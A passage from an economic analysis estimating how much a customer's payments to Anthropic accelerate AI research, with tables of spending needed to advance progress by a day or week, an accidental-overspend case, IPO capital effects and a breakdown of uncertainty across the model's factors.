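Two of the factors may also be higher for a long-term customer, because developers can plan for its payments and suppliers have time to build more chips. Raising p to 0.5 and c to 0.75 increases the 28 seconds to 70.

### Where the customers differ

The table uses the same factors for all three customers so that only the size of the bill changes. In practice, a subscriber's effect depends heavily on how much they use the model. The margin on a $20 plan turns negative once the subscriber's monthly usage exceeds about $110 at API prices.

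Anthropic's margin on the application's spending depends on where the application buys. Fried reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Resellers' cuts come to 6 to 10 percent of all revenue, so the average cut on a marketplace sale is about 12 to 20 cents per dollar, much less than the 41 cents estimated for Amazon. A typical marketplace sale would therefore leave Anthropic 59 to 67 cents per dollar, close to the central value of 0.65.

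For a top-five customer, the net-new share could be well below 0.3. If a programming tool of that size closed, many of its users would probably switch to Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and frontier developers would still be paid. At a net-new share of 0.1, a year's payments would save about two hours instead of six. But Anthropic surely includes a customer of this size in its forecasts when it signs contracts for chips, which makes a higher pass-through plausible. Doubling the pass-through, p, to 0.6 would raise the saving from about two hours to a little over four.

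### What a day and a week cost

To bring AI progress forward by one day with a one-off payment, a customer has to add a day's worth of research spending, which is $247 million at $90 billion a year. Only 2.9 percent of the customer's API bill adds to research in the central case, so the bill has to be $8.4 billion.

| API spending needed | If every factor is high | Central | If every factor is low |
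|---|---|---|---|
| One day, one-off payment | $310 million | $8.4 billion | $550 billion |
| One week, one-off payment | $2.2 billion | $59 billion | $3.8 trillion |
| One day, sustained | $490 million a year | $31 billion a year | $2.9 trillion a year |
| One week, sustained | $3.4 billion a year | About $215 billion a year | $20 trillion a year |

In the central case, no known customer spends enough to speed up AI progress by a day. Anthropic's five largest customers together paid $8.3 billion in nine months, almost exactly the one-off spending needed for one day. If every factor is high, each of the five speeds up progress by more than a day, and their average spending is just enough for a week. The amounts in the low column are more than customers could pay.

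Other companies could grow to that size. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that these payments were less than 0.1 percent of their expenses in the third quarter. If they spent ten times as much, it would still be less than 1 percent. But research budgets are growing too, and if they quadruple in a year, the price of a day rises from $8.4 billion to $34 billion.

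These prices apply to one customer's decision while everyone else carries on as before, so they can't simply be scaled up to all customers at once. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October. If all its customers gave up frontier models, no rival would pick up their spending, so the net-new share would be 1. With the other factors at their central values, research would lose $7.8 billion a year of chip time, or 8.7 percent of the total, and progress would come about nine days later.

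A company with no revenue would probably cut research more deeply than that. If Anthropic stopped research altogether, its $27 billion a year would disappear from the pool. At a chip response of 0.5, other developers or outside users would take up half of the lost chip time, and the delay would be about 16 days. This estimate counts only chips, not the work of Anthropic's researchers.

### A payment that slows research

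In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, an AI consultant describes a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is second-hand and the client is unnamed. Spending like this could slow research, because no developer would have rented chips for it in advance.

At 18 cents per dollar, answering those requests takes $90 million worth of chip time. Suppose Anthropic has no spare chips and takes all of that time from research. At $90 billion a year, losing that much delays progress by almost nine hours at the end of that month.

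Anthropic was already paying for the chips, so it keeps about $485 million after support and payment costs. The net-new share is 1, since no rival would have made the same mistake. With p at 0.3 and c at 0.5, the money later buys $73 million of chip time for research. That is $17 million less than what research lost, so the customer has slowed progress permanently. If research budgets have quadrupled by the time Anthropic spends the money, the remaining delay is about 25 minutes.

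Research gains more than it loses only if p × c is above about 0.19, and the central values give 0.15. A small change is enough to reverse the result. If a quarter of the chip time came from idle machines instead of experiments, research would lose only $68 million worth of chip time, and the net effect would be a slight speedup.

### A payment that attracts investors

Anthropic's IPO shows how much an investor multiplier could add. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the price was above the expected range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. That is about 19 times its annualized revenue. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), or about $1 per dollar of annualized revenue.

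Suppose the $10 million customer also brings in capital at this rate. In the central case, each dollar it pays leaves 65 cents after the cost of serving it, and 19.5 cents of that goes to research compute. If Anthropic also puts 30 percent of the new capital into research compute, that adds 30 cents. Pass-through rises from 0.3 to 0.76, and the one-off saving rises from 1 minute 42 seconds to 4 minutes 20 seconds. If Anthropic quickly spent all the new capital on research compute, pass-through would be 1.84 and the payment would save about ten and a half minutes.

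Both figures assume that investors pay as much for the next dollar of revenue as for the average one, but they probably pay less. A customer who signs up now also can't affect the price of the shares Anthropic sold in November, only how much money it raises later.

### How the uncertainty multiplies

The low and high columns are more extreme than the evidence justifies, because every factor would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each of the five factors has an independent 5 percent chance of falling below its low value, the chance that all five do is about one in three million.

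A simpler example shows how independent errors combine. Suppose that a result depends on five factors, and that each has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three of its central value. Multiplying five threefold errors would put the result off by a factor of 243. But some errors will usually cancel others, and on a logarithmic scale the spread grows only with the square root of the number of factors:

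3^√5 = 11.7

The result is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 12 in either direction. If the central estimate is two minutes, the 90 percent range runs from 10 seconds to 23 minutes.

The average is also well above the median. If the errors are lognormal, the logarithm of the result has a standard deviation of √5 × ln 3 / 1.645, or 1.49. The mean is then e^(1.49²/2) times the median, or about three times. The expected time saved in this example is therefore about six minutes, even though the true figure is more likely to be below the two-minute median than above six minutes.

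The factors in the table are, on the whole, less uncertain than this. If we treat their low and high values as 90 percent ranges, the one-off result is uncertain by a factor of about seven in either direction. For the $10 million customer, the range is 14 seconds to 12 minutes, with a mean of about three and a half minutes.

This is only an approximation, because the net-new share, margin and chip response can't exceed 1, and pass-through can exceed 1 only with help from investors. Very high results are therefore less likely than a lognormal distribution implies. Even if all four were 1 and research cost only $60 billion a year, $10 million would save 88 minutes.

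Some factors also move together. A chip shortage makes customers more expensive to serve, stops developers from spending their money on research, and means that more of what they do spend goes to higher prices. If m, p and c always rose and fell together, the uncertainty would be about thirteenfold instead of sevenfold. Other links narrow the uncertainty. For example, when a developer devotes more of its money to research, both p and R rise, and those changes partly cancel.

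### Which factors matter most

The next table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at their central values.

| Factor | One-off time saved by $10 million | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 17 seconds to 5 minutes 42 seconds | 20 |
| Net-new share | 34 seconds to 5 minutes 8 seconds | 9 |
| Chip response | 1 minute 2 seconds to 2 minutes 24 seconds | 2.3 |
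| Margin after serving | 1 minute 3 seconds to 2 minutes 14 seconds | 2.1 |
| Research spending | 1 minute 17 seconds to 2 minutes 34 seconds | 2.0 |

For sustained spending, the value of 1 percent more compute has the third-largest effect on the result. Varying it gives results between 20 and 65 seconds, a ratio of 3.3.

Pass-through and the net-new share account for almost 90 percent of the uncertainty in the one-off result, measured by variance on a logarithmic scale. Company accounts are most informative about the margin, but knowing the margin exactly would barely narrow the sevenfold range. Knowing pass-through exactly would cut the range to less than fourfold.

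An application company can't measure pass-through, but it can estimate its own net-new share. It knows which rivals sell similar products, and it can ask its users what they would do if the company closed. If most would switch to another product built on a frontier model, the share is close to the low value, and $10 million saves about half a minute. If most would go back to doing the work by hand, $10 million saves about five minutes.
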